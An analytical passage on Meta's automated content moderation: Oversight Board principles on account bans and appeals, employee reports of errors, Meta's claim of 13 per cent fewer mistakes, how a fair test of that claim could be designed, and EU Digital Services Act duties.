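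The Board based these findings on its reading of Meta's rules and the company's answers to its questions. Separately, the case drew more than 750 public comments, many from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them or who said it had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and some had paid for a subscription that promised support but got no useful help.

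The Oversight Board calls many of these experiences anecdotal. People who felt unfairly treated had more reason to comment than those whose appeals had worked, and the Board did not investigate each story, so the comments are not evidence of how often Meta makes such mistakes. They are still useful for deciding what to check in Meta's records, which should include when each appeal arrived, when it ended and whether a person opened it.

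McConnell writes that Meta disables "billions" of accounts every year. Most of these are probably fake accounts. In its report on measures against disinformation in Europe, Meta (2026) says it acted against 692 million and 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the last two quarters of 2025, almost 1.8 billion in six months. An error rate calculated across all disabled accounts could therefore be extremely low even if the company often banned real people by mistake.

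The Board proposed principles that would address much of what happened to Ruth. Users should be able to see the rule they broke, the role of automation and the status of any appeal, even after losing access to their account. They should be able to give written reasons when they appeal, and platforms should prioritize human review for borderline cases. The Board considers an appeal ineffective if the platform just reruns the same automated process on the same information.

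The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules and after how many government requests, with breakdowns by region and language. Its list does not include the number of appeals, how many succeed or how long they take. Without those figures, the public could see how many accounts Meta had disabled but not whether its appeals process worked.

Because the case was a pilot, these were guiding principles for the whole industry, not formal recommendations to Meta. Meta had promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to implement the decision, but the Board upheld the ban, so Meta did not have to restore anything. Meta says it has committed to implement, or consider the feasibility of, 80 per cent of 326 recommendations from earlier cases. That figure therefore includes changes it may decide against.

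### What employees reported in November

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published warnings from several anonymous Meta employees. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) summarises their account. The employees said that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, and that the automated systems misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and often deleted acceptable posts. They also said that users found it much harder to reach someone who could reverse a decision, even if they knew someone at Meta.

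Employees are well placed to know how small their teams have become and how appeals reach them, but less able to estimate the error rate across billions of posts. People whose colleagues are losing their jobs may also notice the replacement's mistakes more than its successes. Some employees said they could not rule out political influence on the algorithms, but acknowledged that this was difficult to verify. Meta denied treating users differently because of their politics.

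Numbers from outside the company are hard to interpret too. Repro Uncensored, a group that records online censorship, documented 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of these were on Meta's platforms, while Arab48 attributes all 657 to Meta. Both figures are far above the 210 that the group recorded on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, but part of the increase could be because more people knew where to report. The group's records don't show that each removal was a mistake or that AI caused it. For example, Meta attributed most of its account removals in Brazil to court orders or election rules.

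The group's data on appeals are more troubling. Of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, the group had a documented reply in only 98, about a third, and did not know whether a person had written any of those replies. Some users may have received a reply without telling the group. Still, it is easier to verify whether Meta replied than whether a reply was wrong, and Meta could check the cases without a documented reply against its own records.

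### How to check the claim of 13 per cent fewer mistakes

Meta responded to the employees by citing internal tests in which its newest systems made on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 per cent more real violations. It had given the Financial Times the same figures earlier in the year. Infobae found no account of how Meta had run the tests, what it had counted as a mistake or which languages it had included.

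The claim is plausible because reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and disagree with one another, and a machine could easily do better on many routine decisions. It is also compatible with much of what the employees described. The table shows two ways to divide the same hypothetical set of mistakes.

| | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes | 100 | 87 |
| In English | 80 | 57 |
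| In Arabic | 20 | 30 |
| Wrongly deleted posts | 95 | 67 |
| Wrongly disabled accounts | 5 | 20 |

The AI makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall, but it makes 50 per cent more in Arabic and wrongly disables four times as many accounts. According to leaked Meta documents cited in EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), the company's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. That figure comes from much older systems and does not describe the new ones, but it shows how badly a system can perform in one language.

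Meta's own results suggest that the systems perform better on some subjects than on others. In its test on sexual solicitation, they reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60 per cent. If the average reduction of 13 per cent comes from comparable tests, the systems must have done worse than that average in some other areas, where they may have made more mistakes than people did.

The total number of mistakes also depends on the number of decisions. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 10 per cent, and the AI's error rate is 8.7 per cent, which is 13 per cent lower. If the company uses the AI to make 2,000 decisions because it is cheaper, mistakes rise from 100 to 174. Users need to know whether "fewer mistakes" means a lower error rate or a smaller total.

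A convincing test would use a random sample of real cases, including posts that the AI left alone. People and the AI would judge the same posts with the same information. Experts who know the language would then decide each case without seeing either answer. These experts would come from outside Meta, because relying on its own reviewers would hide any mistakes they share with the models. Meta would report wrongful removals and missed violations separately, for each language and kind of penalty.

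Such a test would have to be large. With separate samples for people and AI, it would need about 7,900 decisions in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10 to 8.7 per cent at the usual significance level. Repeating it for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 190,000 decisions by people and as many by the AI. Having both judge the same posts could reduce these numbers considerably. A company that moderates billions of items can run a test of this size, and it may already have much of the data.

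The test should also follow some cases through to appeal. If the AI makes fewer mistakes but it becomes harder for users to get them corrected, more mistakes may remain than before. For example, 100 mistakes with 40 corrected leave 60 people wrongly affected, while 87 mistakes with 10 corrected leave 77.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks, including risks to free expression and elections, at least once a year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider how their moderation systems influence the risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as testing algorithms or changing the moderation process.

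The platform carries out this assessment itself, so its value depends on who can examine the evidence. Independent auditors must review compliance every year, and Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks. In October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to public data. In December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing such access.

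The Oversight Board announced its own research into moderation by language models on 1 October 2026. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) states that its purpose is to guide the technology industry on protecting free expression and reducing harm. To judge whether Meta's systems protect expression or reduce harm better than people do, the Board would need the individual test cases behind the 13 per cent figure, including the posts.
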